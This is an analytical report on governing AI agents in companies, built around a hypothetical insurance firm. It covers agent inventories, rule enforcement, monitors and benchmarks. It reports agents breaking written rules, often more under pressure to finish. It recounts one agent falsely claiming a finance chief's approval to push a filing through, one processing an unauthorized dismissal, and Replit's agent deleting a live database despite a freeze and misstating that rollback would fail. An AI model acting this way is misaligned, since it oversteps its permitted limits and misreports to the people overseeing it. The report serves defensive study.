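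Wijen suggests designing the main rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging people to adopt the goal as their own, and allowing special rules for particular settings. The insurance company, for example, could write a separate rule for repair contractors, which would let it enforce the general rule without delaying repairs.

### Security investment and breaches in US hospitals

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues asked whether the way hospitals adopt technology affects how well their security investments work. They distinguished symbolic adoption, meant mainly to look legitimate, from substantive adoption, which builds a practice into the work. Their sample grew from 3,998 US hospitals in 2005 to 5,882 in 2013, with 938 recorded breaches over the period. They measured investment by the number of security technologies each hospital used, such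 as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners, averaged over the years.

The researchers could not observe which hospitals had built security into their work. They instead assumed that there were two hidden groups whose risk of a breach changed differently over time. A statistical model, called a growth mixture model, used each hospital's breach history to estimate how likely it was to belong to each group. The part of the model that matters here can be written as:

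log odds of a breach = (*a* + *b* × technologies) + (*c* + *d* × technologies) × years since 2005

The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a breach to the chance of no breach. Each group has its own starting risk, *a*, and its own trend, *c*, apart from any effect of technology. *b* measures how breach risk differed in 2005 between hospitals with more and fewer technologies, and *d* measures how that difference changed each year. The *p*-values below show how often chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero if the true value were zero.

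| Group | *b*: association in 2005 | *d*: change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | −0.12 (*p* = 0.52) | 0.06 (*p* ≈ 0.05) |
| Substantive | 0.38 (*p* < 0.01) | 0.02 (*p* = 0.15) |
| Both, assuming the same effect | 0.34 (*p* < 0.01) | 0.02 (*p* ≈ 0.10) |

In the symbolic group, the likelihood of a breach rose with investment. The substantive group showed no statistically significant trend. For hospitals with an average number of technologies, the model's estimated chance of a breach in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group than in the substantive group.

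The researchers used theories like Meyer and Rowan's to predict seven characteristics of hospitals in the symbolic group, and six predictions held. These hospitals tended to be older, smaller, for-profit, faith-based, part of smaller health systems, and less inclined to adopt unusual technologies. Contrary to the seventh prediction, teaching hospitals were more likely to be substantive adopters than symbolic ones.

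These characteristics are the main justification for the groups' names, because the researchers inferred the groups from breach histories and named them afterwards. The model identified the symbolic group partly by its rising breaches, so the 38-point gap is not independent evidence that symbolic adoption causes breaches. Small, old hospitals may also have more breaches because they lack money or skilled staff, however sincere their efforts. The symbolic group was probably small. Only about 2% of all hospitals had a recorded breach in 2013, so if the model fits that year well, a group with at least a 38% chance of a breach could contain at most about one hospital in 20.

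The researchers had also predicted that investment would reduce breaches, but hospitals with more security technologies had more breaches overall, and investment did not significantly reduce them over time even among substantive adopters. Angst and colleagues suggest that well-publicized security may attract hackers or signal that a hospital has valuable data. When they checked whether breaches were prompting hospitals to buy more technology, their results barely changed. Better detection could also help explain the higher number of breaches, since the data include only reported ones.

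The contrast between the groups is also weaker than it appears from the *p*-values. The difference between 0.06 and 0.02 is about 1.2 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The substantive group also started with a higher *b*. For 2013, eight years into the data, the equation gives an association of 0.54 per additional technology in the substantive group and 0.36 in the symbolic one. Investment was therefore associated with breaches at least as strongly among substantive adopters as among symbolic ones, although the association had grown faster in the symbolic group.

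The breach count also needs care. When a health system had a breach, the researchers counted one for every hospital in the system, reasoning that most hospitals share patient records across their system. A single incident at a large chain could count dozens of times. The yearly total jumped from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37. For 2005 to 2010, the researchers counted 515 affected hospitals, while an earlier study that used the same databases but did not count this way found 234. The measure of investment is also crude because it gives antivirus software the same weight as an iris scanner and does not show whether a hospital used a technology in every department.

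The study is consistent with the idea that security tools work poorly unless an organization builds them into its work, but it doesn't establish this. It gives stronger reason to doubt that the number of security products an organization owns indicates how well protected it is. The insurance company's board should not assume from a list of ten AI controls that the company is safer than one with five.

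### The case for unenforced policies

An unenforced policy can still do some good. Meyer and Rowan deny that confidence and good faith are fraudulent in organizations whose daily work departs from their formal policies. People who publicly support a policy often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. Meyer and Rowan leave open whether this arrangement serves society better in the long run than close attention to efficiency would.

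An organization can also begin to follow a policy some time after adopting it. One bank in the study by Crilly and colleagues formally adopted its social responsibility policy in 2004, well after the other companies, and had a mediocre record when the researchers interviewed its managers. Later ratings suggested that compliance had improved. But the policy may not have caused the improvement, because the managers also gave considerable weight to the business opportunities in social responsibility.

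The insurance company's export rule could similarly be useful before anyone enforces it. Engineers can't configure a block until someone has decided what to forbid. The rule can also make a particular manager responsible for approvals, and it gives a security manager a strong argument for a better mail filter, which is that the company is failing to follow its own policy. The security manager still may not get the money for the filter. At a mining company that Crilly and colleagues classified as faking it, the executive in charge of compliance wanted coworkers to take safety and the environment more seriously, but they considered such concerns out of scope because they focused on financial results.

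Norms are also likely to restrain agents less than people, even when the rule is in an agent's prompt. The bank had years to bring its practice into line with its policy, but an agent with access to customer records could export them on the day the insurance company publishes its rule.

People need not overestimate the protection an unenforced policy gives them if the company is open about not enforcing it. The insurance company could add a sentence to its AI policy: "We do not yet block unapproved exports, but we plan to do so by March." Meyer and Rowan's argument suggests that it might not want to, because by promising reform it would admit that the present arrangement is inadequate and lose some of the legitimacy that the policy was supposed to provide.

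Crilly and colleagues found that companies can also have an incentive to carry out their policies. Outsiders who can't easily check companies' claims are wary of all of them, so a company that wants their close cooperation can benefit from letting them see it carry out its policies. The insurance company has a reason to block unapproved exports, or at least to admit that it doesn't, if the bank that sells its insurance asks for evidence of the block, but it has little reason to do either if the bank asks only for a copy of the AI policy.

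## Agents that are missing from the inventory

Suppose the bank does ask for evidence, and the home insurance company tries to show that its AI agents cannot export customer records without approval. It starts from its agent inventory, a list of agents with their owners and permissions. The inventory doesn't include the agent that the claims analyst built as a weekend project. Such gaps are common. Most organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year.

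### How agents escape the list

Many agents start inside software the company has already approved. If the claims analyst's office software has a menu for building an agent that reads a mailbox and fills in a spreadsheet, the analyst may see no more reason to report the agent than to report a new formula. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), based on its survey for Zenity, describes adoption as decentralized, with most organizations using several platforms and running agents in departments ranging from engineering to customer service. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Reaching Data No One Approved* (2026) reports that 20% of the security executives in Okta's survey left agent management to individual teams.

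Vendors also bring AI into a company, sometimes without the buyer noticing. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) hired the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials later told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had not known the service used AI. An agent could arrive the same way, for example if an update to the insurance company's claims software adds an assistant that emails repair contractors. The manager who signed the contract three years ago would have no reason to fill in a registration form.

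Developers can run coding agents on their own computers and add AI to a browser or code editor through extensions. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Risk Report* (2026) lists such extensions among its top five AI risks and says most organizations don't notice them.

Other agents drop off the list, or never reach it, because they belonged to an abandoned pilot. Their credentials, such as passwords and access keys, may keep working. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, describes a survey of 1,000 employees of US companies, half in IT and security and half in software development. 1Password, which sells software for managing passwords and access, found that 40% of the developers gave agents access that stayed live after the task ended. One network administrator blamed a major outage on an agent with an expired credential that nobody knew about until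 systems failed.

Neither finding counts abandoned pilots, but both suggest how one could keep its access. The end of a pilot may not trigger any formal process. Companies often fail to remove access even when an employee leaves, which usually does trigger one. In an earlier 1Password survey, 34% of employees had accessed a former employer's account, data or apps, according to BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage AI and SaaS use safely*.

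Replacing every key on a schedule would eventually cut off a forgotten agent. But Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) cites a survey by the training company SANS in which 92% failed to replace machine credentials within 90 days. Deleting a key from a program doesn't disable the key, and Orca points out that anyone with access to the program's version history can still recover it.

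### What auditors found on government lists

A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law have required US agencies to compile inventories of their AI uses, and GAO has compared some of these lists with what the agencies used. The lists count "use cases", many of which are not agents, but the audits are still valuable because someone outside the agency checked the list.

The IRS inventory grew from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It still omitted ID.me's identity checks and several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. IRS policy already required staff to report all AI. The officials responsible for the missing entries told GAO they knew about the governance process but not that it covered AI from contractors. The investigators also worried that an entry might reveal sensitive information,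 though they planned to submit seven more. GAO gives these omissions as examples, so the total may be higher.

The existing entries were often poor. GAO found at least one problem in 62 of them, and nearly 10% of use cases lacked a status or a stage of development. After staff cuts in 2025, officials accepted entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit because they preferred a partial entry to none. Such entries help to find AI, but they don't give an engineer enough information to set an agent's permissions. The IRS agreed with GAO's recommendations, and in February 2026 it published a policy that specifies when AI from outside suppliers belongs in the inventory.

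From 2021 to 2023, the Small Business Administration (SBA) believed it had no AI to report publicly. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, found that the SBA had been using a machine learning system to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs. Officials explained that they had not asked about AI outside the Chief Information Officer's office, so they may well have believed that their empty list was complete.

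The SBA introduced a central submission form in 2024 and compiled an internal list of 21 use cases, but didn't publish an inventory until March 2026. That inventory listed 2025 operational dates for seven use cases, although officials told GAO that all seven were still in early development and had no end users. An inventory can therefore also include systems that aren't in use. In September 2026, the SBA's inspector general said the agency still needed an AI governance board and a better way to classify high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

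These two agencies may be worse than most, but errors in early inventories were common. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories, two of which listed systems that were not AI.

The Department of Homeland Security did better. GAO found that the department's January 2026 inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). However, checking that entries are complete can't reveal a system that has no entry. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) gives a figure of 378 use cases at the Department of Defense, but that is the number officials said the department had reported, so it could also leave out systems.

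### What each search misses

Registration works only if people know that the rule applies to them, so companies also search for agents that nobody registered.

They can start with contracts and expenses. IRS procurement officials warned GAO that keyword searches could miss AI because contracts tend to describe the results an agency wants, not the technology, but an official who had tested such searches thought they were feasible. Expense records would show that the insurance company pays for an AI service, but one invoice can cover any number of agents. The records would also miss free tools and AI features in software the company already pays for.

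Network records can show that a computer in the claims department keeps contacting an AI provider, but they may not show whether an agent is acting or a person is asking a chatbot for help with a letter. They may also miss an agent entirely if it runs in a vendor's data center and never uses the company's network, or if it uses a model stored on a laptop and doesn't contact an AI provider.

Login records cover agents that use company accounts, but often list them under someone else's name. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* bases its headline result on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. According to Kiteworks, 21% of the executives in Okta's survey relied on shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions, which can make several agents look like one. Many companies collect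 login records through single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many apps, but BetaNews reports that 30% of apps are outside it.

A cloud scan examines the software and settings in a company's cloud accounts, so it doesn't depend on what anyone remembers or admits. Orca sells such scans, and its report uses data from more than 1,200 customers' production systems in the second quarter of 2026. The report found that 51.5% of these customers had adopted AI to build their own applications. Of those adopters, 56.2%, or about 29% of all the customers, had deployed agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents.

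You can't tell from an installed framework how many agents a company has built with it, or whether any are running. Orca counted 786 agents on Amazon's Bedrock service at "8% of organizations", and reports an average of roughly 15 per organization that uses Bedrock. But 8% of 1,200 organizations would be 96, with about eight agents each. The numbers fit better if the 8% refers to AI adopters, which would mean about 50 organizations with roughly 16 agents each.

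Orca acknowledges some gaps in its data. Its ranking of AI models reflects use through Microsoft's cloud and leaves out Anthropic's Claude models, and its count of data connections on Bedrock excludes any that staff built elsewhere. The data covers only production systems, so it provides little information about agents on employees' laptops. The figures also don't show how many of the agents were in the customers' own inventories.

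Orca's scans also found at least one AI key in an insecure location at 29.5% of AI adopters. Among organizations using Anthropic's software kit, the share rose from 13% in Orca's 2024 report to 40%, while among users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it fell from 35% to 24.9%. Anyone who finds an exposed key may be able to run an unlisted agent on the company's account.

### Agents with more access than their entry shows

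An agent can also be in the inventory but have the wrong permissions. In 1Password's survey, agents were accessing unapproved data at 41% of organizations. Atwell adds that agents access roughly twice as much as their companies have approved, and Kiteworks repeats this as about twice as much data. The underlying chart compares the *types* of data, such as HR records, that agents are approved to access with those they can access in practice. So the doubling probably means that, for each type, about twice as many respondents said agents could access it as said agents were approved to, which would not measure the amount of data.

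These findings are based on employees' reports rather than measurements of access, and several respondents may work for the same company. They may also miss the worst cases, since a third of the IT and security staff had no idea how many agents or other machine identities their company used. Half of the respondents who called their company's approach to agents "highly secure" reported that they could not fully see which agents were using credentials.

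Developers were more likely than IT and security staff to report gaps in how their company manages agents (67% versus 57%). Developers may know about agents that the security team doesn't, or they may not notice controls that the security team knows about. If the first explanation is right, a company that asks only its security team will underestimate those gaps.

### Estimating what no list contains

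A company can estimate how many agents were missed by every search by comparing two lists of the agents it found. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose the insurance company's registry holds 120 agents, its network logs show 90, and 60 appear in both. The logs picked up half of the registered agents. If they also picked up half of all agents, the 90 in the logs are half of the total:

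120 × 90 / 60 = 180

The two lists together contain 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents, which leaves about 30 of the estimated 180 on neither list. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the total has a 95% range of roughly 160 to 200 from chance alone.

The most important assumption is independence, meaning that registered and unregistered agents are equally likely to appear in the logs. This assumption often fails. The IT department probably registered the support agent and also routed its traffic through the monitored network, while the claims analyst did neither for the weekend project. When the same agents tend to be on both lists, the overlap can be large even if both lists are incomplete, which makes the estimate too low.

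In this example, 30 agents are in the logs but not the registry. The total depends on what share of all unregistered agents those 30 represent:

| Share of unregistered agents in the logs | Unregistered agents | All agents | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40 | 160 | 10 |
| 50% (independence) | 60 | 180 | 30 |
| 25% | 120 | 240 | 90 |
| 10% | 300 | 420 | 270 |

The company can't tell from the two lists alone which row is right. The standard estimate is too high if unregistered agents are easier to find in the logs than registered ones, as in the first row. It is also too high if the registry includes agents that no longer run, or if the company fails to recognize the same agent under two names. For example, if 70 agents were on both lists and the company missed ten of those matches, it would estimate 180 agents instead of 154.

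The company must also count agents the same way on both lists. The IRS and GAO disagreed over whether a code translator and a chatbot used in the same workflow should have one inventory entry or two.

A third list can help, especially if it misses agents for different reasons than the first two. The company could take the agents it found in expense records but not in the registry, and check how many also appear in the logs. If only a quarter do, the third row of the table becomes more plausible than the second. But no comparison will count an agent that could not appear on any list, such as one that runs entirely on a laptop with a free model.

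### Full compliance on an incomplete list

Suppose all 120 registered agents have an owner and approved permissions. The insurance company can truthfully tell its board that 100% of the agents in its inventory comply with its policy, and the board may take this to mean all of the company's agents. If none of the unregistered agents comply, the actual rate is 67% if the company has 180 agents in total, and 50% if it has 240. Unregistered agents are probably less likely to comply than registered ones, since registration is often when someone reviews an agent's access.

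Listing every agent would not by itself protect the company, because coverage is only one factor in its total protection. But reporting a compliance rate can discourage the company from completing the list. If the security team adds the 30 agents it found in the logs and none of them comply yet, the rate falls from 100% to 80%. The company knows more about its agents, but a manager whose bonus depends on the rate has a reason not to look for missing ones.

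## How a written rule becomes a limit on what an agent can do

Once the home insurance company has found an agent, it can start limiting what the agent does. The company has this rule: "No agent may export customer records without approval." To enforce it, someone has to define its terms, turn the definitions into a condition that software can test, put the test at a point every export must pass through, and supply it with facts about the agent, the user, the data and earlier actions. Part of what the company meant can be lost at each step.

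### Making the rule precise

The rule doesn't specify who can approve an export, whether one approval covers a single file or a year of files, or whether a homeowner's address in a message to a roofer counts as a customer record. People can settle these questions as they come up, but software applies whatever answer an engineer gave it in advance.

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, present a system for writing these answers down. Deontic logic is the logic of permission and duty. Their language has permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations, which waive an obligation. One of their examples is close to the insurance company's rule. Adapted to the company, it has four parts:

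1. No agent may export a regulated dataset.
2. An agent may export a regulated dataset if it presents a credential from the compliance department.
3. Rule 2 overrides rule 1.
4. Anything that no rule permits is forbidden.

The company could attach an obligation to rule 2, such as notifying the privacy officer of every export. The software can record the obligation when it permits an export and raise an alarm if the deadline passes without a notice, but it relies on the agent to send the notice.

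These four rules are much more exact than the original sentence, but they still allow things the company would not want. The condition in the published example checks who issued the credential but not which dataset or recipient it covers. An agent with approval to send claims data to an auditor could use the same credential to send the customer list to the marketing firm. An engineer could fix this by writing the dataset, the recipient and an expiry date into the credential, but would have to notice the problem first.

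The company also has to define "customer records" as a category. In Joshi and colleagues' system, a rule about a broad class covers every type of data that someone has declared to belong to it. A ban on reading health information, for example, also applies to genetic test results without naming them. This is easier to maintain than listing every type in each rule. But a spreadsheet that the support agent compiled a minute ago has no declared type, so the rule may not cover it.

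Some rules are hard to turn into automated checks. The insurance company can test whether a manager approved an export, but it can't easily test whether the manager had a good reason. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be simple conditions, such as whether a certain step has happened, and suggest templates that compliance staff could fill in without programming. Joshi and colleagues consider writing policies at scale an open problem because it takes expertise in both governance and logic. A language model could help draft the rules, but if one also judges each action, it might allow an export one day and block the same export the next.

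### What the check has to know

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) = probability that the next action violates the policy

*A* is the agent's identity, including registered facts such as its owner and purpose. *P* is the agent's path, the steps it has taken so far in this task, with the input and output of each. *s* is the agent's proposed next action. Σ is a record shared by all the company's agents, for example of which agents have read which kinds of data. The function must give the same result for the same inputs so that an auditor can reproduce a decision.

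Different controls use different inputs to this function. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy function, because it doesn't evaluate actions. A permission fixed at setup usually depends only on *A* and the type of action. A check on a single action can also use details such as the recipient and the attachment. A check on a sequence of actions uses *P* and sometimes Σ.

Suppose the insurance company forbids AI agents to send more than 50 customer records to an outside firm without approval, and an agent tries to send 200.

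| Control | Facts it uses | One email with 200 records | Five emails with 40 records each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Whatever the model takes into account | Less likely to go out | Less likely to go out |
| Permission fixed at setup | Agent and type of action | Goes out if the agent may send email | All go out if the agent may send email |
| Check on single actions | Also the recipient and contents | Blocked | All go out |
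| Check on sequences | Also earlier actions | Blocked | The first goes out, the other four are blocked |

Even a check on sequences can be too crude. One of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies scores every message to an outsider by the most sensitive data the agent has read during the task. The insurance company's support agent routinely reads a customer's account and then emails that customer. Under this policy, an ordinary reply would get the same score as the export if both followed a read of equally sensitive data. To tell them apart, the check would also need information on whose accounts the agent had opened and whether the recipient was that customer.

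Such facts may exist in a company without reaching either the agent or the check. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share a folder of onboarding files with a new engineer. One file is a confidential staffing plan that the HR department has left there temporarily, but nothing the agent can read marks it as restricted. Wu and Gong tested five models on 60 such cases and 60 similar cases in which the action was allowed. Depending on the model, agents broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Wu and Gong hid the relevant facts on purpose, so these numbers don't show how often such violations happen at work.

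Wu and Gong also compared two checks on these agents' actions. A filter that examined only the content was right 68.8% of the time, while a check that also used facts about people, documents and earlier steps was right 93.0% of the time. The second check had the advantage of a complete record of a fictional organization with 30 contacts and 40 documents. A real company's records are likely to be larger and less consistent.

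A check can't distinguish between agents that share an account, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists shared accounts among the most common ways for agents to log in. A check can also rely on wrong information. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorizing agents' actions, warns that a compromised directory can supply the wrong address even when the check follows its rule correctly.

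### Following data from one step to the next

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a check should allow a command once and refuse the identical command later. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website. It then overwrites the report file with a confidential inventory and uploads the file again with the same command. A check that examines only the command can't distinguish the two uploads.

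Tether, the system they built, gives each file a label and updates the labels as data moves:

1. The report is labeled "public", so Tether allows the first upload.
2. The inventory is labeled "sensitive", so copying it over the report makes the report "sensitive" too.
3. The policy permits uploads only of public files, so Tether refuses the second upload.

The label would still reach the report if the agent first passed the inventory through several temporary files.

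Tether finds out what a command does by running it on a disposable copy of the file system, holding back its network requests, and recording its calls to the operating system. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them. The trial run also reveals the individual actions inside a script, which a step-by-step check would miss if the agent ran the script as one step.

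Tether can't determine exactly which data a program passes on, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, the second file inherits the first one's label even if the script copied nothing. In tests on two collections of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of legitimate runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. The scope excluded attacks that break no rule about data flow, as well as exchanges with systems Tether can't trace, such as database queries. Tether can block those exchanges but can't follow their data in detail. That would be a serious limitation for the insurance company, which keeps its customer records in a database.

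A sequence can also involve several agents. The support agent might hand its spreadsheet to the marketing department's agent, which has never opened the customer database and regularly emails outside firms. No single agent would both read the database and send the email. Kaptein and colleagues' shared record, Σ, is meant to catch such cases, but they leave open exactly what information one agent's path should pass to another's. They also describe a working system from Kyvvu, a company where at least two of them work. That system's shared record can lag behind events, so it may miss some violations when many agents act at once.

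### What makes an enforcement point reliable

Since the 1970s, computer security has had a standard for enforcement points called the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. It must always be invoked, resist tampering, and be small enough for someone to verify that it works correctly. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies these requirements to a proxy, a program that passes messages between an agent and its tools.

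**Always invoked.** The paper assumes that the agent can reach its tools only through the proxy, so the proxy checks every tool call. A company has to make that assumption true by closing all other routes. *Kairos* (2026) points out that checks on tool calls cover only the actions that an agent declares. Its monitor checks everything that enters or leaves the agent's isolated environment, whichever tool the agent uses.

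Kaptein and colleagues similarly distinguish enforced compliance from voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the policy engine and could skip the call. If the insurance company relies on developers to add this call to each agent, the claims analyst's weekend project probably won't have it. If all outgoing traffic has to pass through the check, it may cover the weekend project even though nobody has registered it. The company also has to decide whether to block or allow actions when the check is out of service. Blocking them keeps the rule in force but stops the support agent from answering customers, while allowing them leaves the rule unenforced during the outage.

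**Resistant to tampering.** *Causality Laundering* runs its monitor as a separate process so that the agent can't change the rules. The records the monitor relies on need protection too. In one test in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to submit a regulatory return that still lacked the finance chief's signature. The agent added a note falsely claiming that the chief had approved the return by email, then submitted it with an override option. The tools required a reason for every override but evidently didn't check whether it was true. If the insurance company's agent can edit the field in which managers record approvals, a block that relies on that field depends on the agent's good behavior, just as an instruction does.

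Agenra and Tether both have cores small enough to verify, written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. With Tether, for example, a developer can prove that a policy never allows network access after an agent reads a sensitive file. But Tether also depends on the operating system, the network proxy, and its own inferences about what each command did, which the proof doesn't cover. A proof also can't supply a rule that the company forgot to write.

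A language model acting as the monitor can't meet this last requirement, because nobody can prove what it will allow. Sistla and colleagues also note that attackers can mislead it with instructions hidden in material it reads. But it may recognize a suspicious message that no fixed rule describes, so it could still be useful alongside a fixed check.

### How often agents break rules that are only instructions

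In recent tests, agents often didn't follow written rules, though the results depended heavily on the model and on where the rule appeared. If agents followed rules reliably, companies would need much less machinery to enforce them.

*Unfinished-Bench*, by Lee and colleagues, has 97 scenarios set in seven fictional organizations. In each one, an agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule, so the right response was to stop and report back. In one version, the rule was in an internal document that the task pointed to. In another, the user stated it directly. The table shows how often agents broke the rule, averaged over 12 models with publicly available weights.

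| Condition | Rule in a document | Rule stated by the user |
|---|---|---|
| No added pressure to finish | 32.2% | 4.7% |
| Pressure to finish | 43.6% | 8.5% |

The researchers pressured agents by telling them to see the task through and sending them back to work up to six times if they stopped early. Under this pressure, and with a rule written in a document, violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

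Making sure an agent has read the export rule is a weak safeguard, because most agents that broke the rule had read it. In 98.3% of the document violations under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's working material before the agent first used one of the organization's tools. In 87 of 98 sampled violations of this kind, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange care for patients, likewise found that agents often broke rules about consent after reading them.

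Putting the rule in the user's request may help much more. But in *Unfinished-Bench*, the requests that stated the rule also identified the items it covered, which agents otherwise had to look up. Part of the improvement may come from that extra information.

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study by the same team. In one task, much like the insurance company's, the team asked agents to send a partner a list of business customers, some of whom the privacy policy did not clear for sharing outside the company. Across this and two other tasks, pressure to finish raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% in four models. The one commercial model went from no violations in 48 runs to 13 in 48. A company that tested this model only without that pressure might have concluded that it always followed the rules. Developers often add such pressure deliberately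 because it helps agents complete long tasks.

The team also asked agents to keep notes on the basis for each decision. This cut violations from 51.4% to 35.4% across three models, but made no difference for one of them, gpt-oss-20b, even though it kept the notes in every run.

Compliance also depends on a rule's wording and on whether someone in authority permits a violation. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that some models followed a rule almost regardless of its verb, while compliance by Grok and DeepSeek models collapsed when the wording was weaker than a command. Compliance collapsed in every model when a manager authorized the violation. This is worrying for the insurance company because a sales manager asked for the export.

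In a test from *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), a company handbook let only two named people authorize a dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them ordered an agent to dismiss an employee immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 processed the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for the required authorization, found none, and went ahead anyway.

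The full test had 65 tasks governed by handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 model configurations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of runs. A run could fail because the agent did something forbidden or because it left out something the handbook required. About 28% of the 824 grading criteria concerned things that agents must not do. The best score was 21.9% when the test came out in June 2026, and Fable 5 raised it to 36.2% by July.

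The export rule matters only when a task conflicts with it, because somebody wants an export that nobody has approved. Most customer tickets involve no such conflict, so agents probably break rules much less often in daily work than in tests designed to create one. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) set performance targets against constraints and found violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8% among 12 models. Since some models already do well in such tests, better models may eventually make instructions a much stronger control.

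### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. The agent came from Replit, whose software builds apps from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, a community for software businesses that Lemkin founded. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent later generated a message saying it had violated instructions not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr's own account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

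Nothing enforced the freeze. SaaStr says that Replit's architecture made enforcement impossible, and that the app kept development and live data in a single database that the agent could access directly. SaaStr's team had assumed the databases were separate, so they were relying on a technical barrier that did not exist as well as an instruction that the agent did not follow.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data. When questioned, the agent said it had panicked. That explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database.

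Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. According to its current documentation, changes made during development don't directly modify live data. This permission is fixed at setup, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent follows instructions. Replit also announced a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any. SaaStr welcomed both but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit had found a strong control for the rule against deleting live data, but a rule against changing the code for a week was harder to enforce.

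### What enforcement costs

An effective check will also block some legitimate work. *Kairos* explains that whether an action is authorized often depends on where the data came from, which a monitor can only estimate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block an action must therefore err toward blocking good actions or allowing bad ones.

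Even a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 tickets a day, one of which involves an unapproved export. If a check catches that ticket but wrongly blocks 2.3% of the others, the lower of Tether's two error rates, it blocks 24 tickets, 23 of them legitimate. At the higher rate, 5.0%, it blocks 51, 50 of them legitimate. Employees who have to release these tickets every day will probably ask for a looser rule.

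Joshi and colleagues describe how financial services companies can gradually relax confirmation requirements until an agent has far more authority than it had as a cautious pilot, without anyone having decided that it should. They suggest writing the limit on the agent's authority into the policy itself, so that raising it requires an authorized change and leaves a record. The checks need not slow agents down much. In preliminary measurements on one machine, their system took less than 10 milliseconds per decision.

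Policies can also interfere with one another. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores from several policies like this:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If the risks are independent, *v* is the probability that an action violates at least one policy. An action with a 5% score on each of 20 policies has a combined score of 64%. A company that blocks everything above 50% would block this action, even though it is unlikely to violate any particular policy.

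For this reason, Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. This is sensible, but it gives the company another way to overestimate its protection. Until someone switches the policy to blocking, a status report can accurately list it as deployed even though it blocks nothing.

A company can avoid some refusals by holding doubtful actions instead. Kairos keeps an agent's outgoing actions in a staging area and can release them later. The insurance company could hold a doubtful email while it checks the recipient. If it then refuses the email, it has to tell the agent, which might otherwise carry on as if the customer had received it.

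Strict controls may also push employees toward agents that the company doesn't control. In May 2026, Gartner argued that companies that apply the same controls to every agent restrict simple agents too much and more autonomous agents too little. It said that restricting simple agents too much slows projects and encourages employees to build agents outside official channels. For read-only agents, Gartner recommends light controls such as narrow data access and usage logs. For agents that act alone, it recommends enforced limits, rapid rollback and automatic shutdown when an agent exceeds a threshold.

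Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after an incident. Its announcement includes no data to support this prediction or the claim about unofficial agents. The claim about unofficial agents is still plausible, because if the claims analyst had to wait six weeks for permission to use an approved agent, she might be tempted to build one over a weekend.

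Suppose a strict check stops 95% of the unapproved exports that reach it, but 30% of all unapproved exports now go through unofficial agents that it doesn't cover. It stops about 67% overall. If a milder check stopped 80% of what reached it, and only 5% went through unofficial agents, it would stop 76% overall. A company could easily choose the strict check by mistake if it counted only the exports that reached each one, because it would be comparing 95% with 80%.

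## When logs and human approvals do not prevent harm

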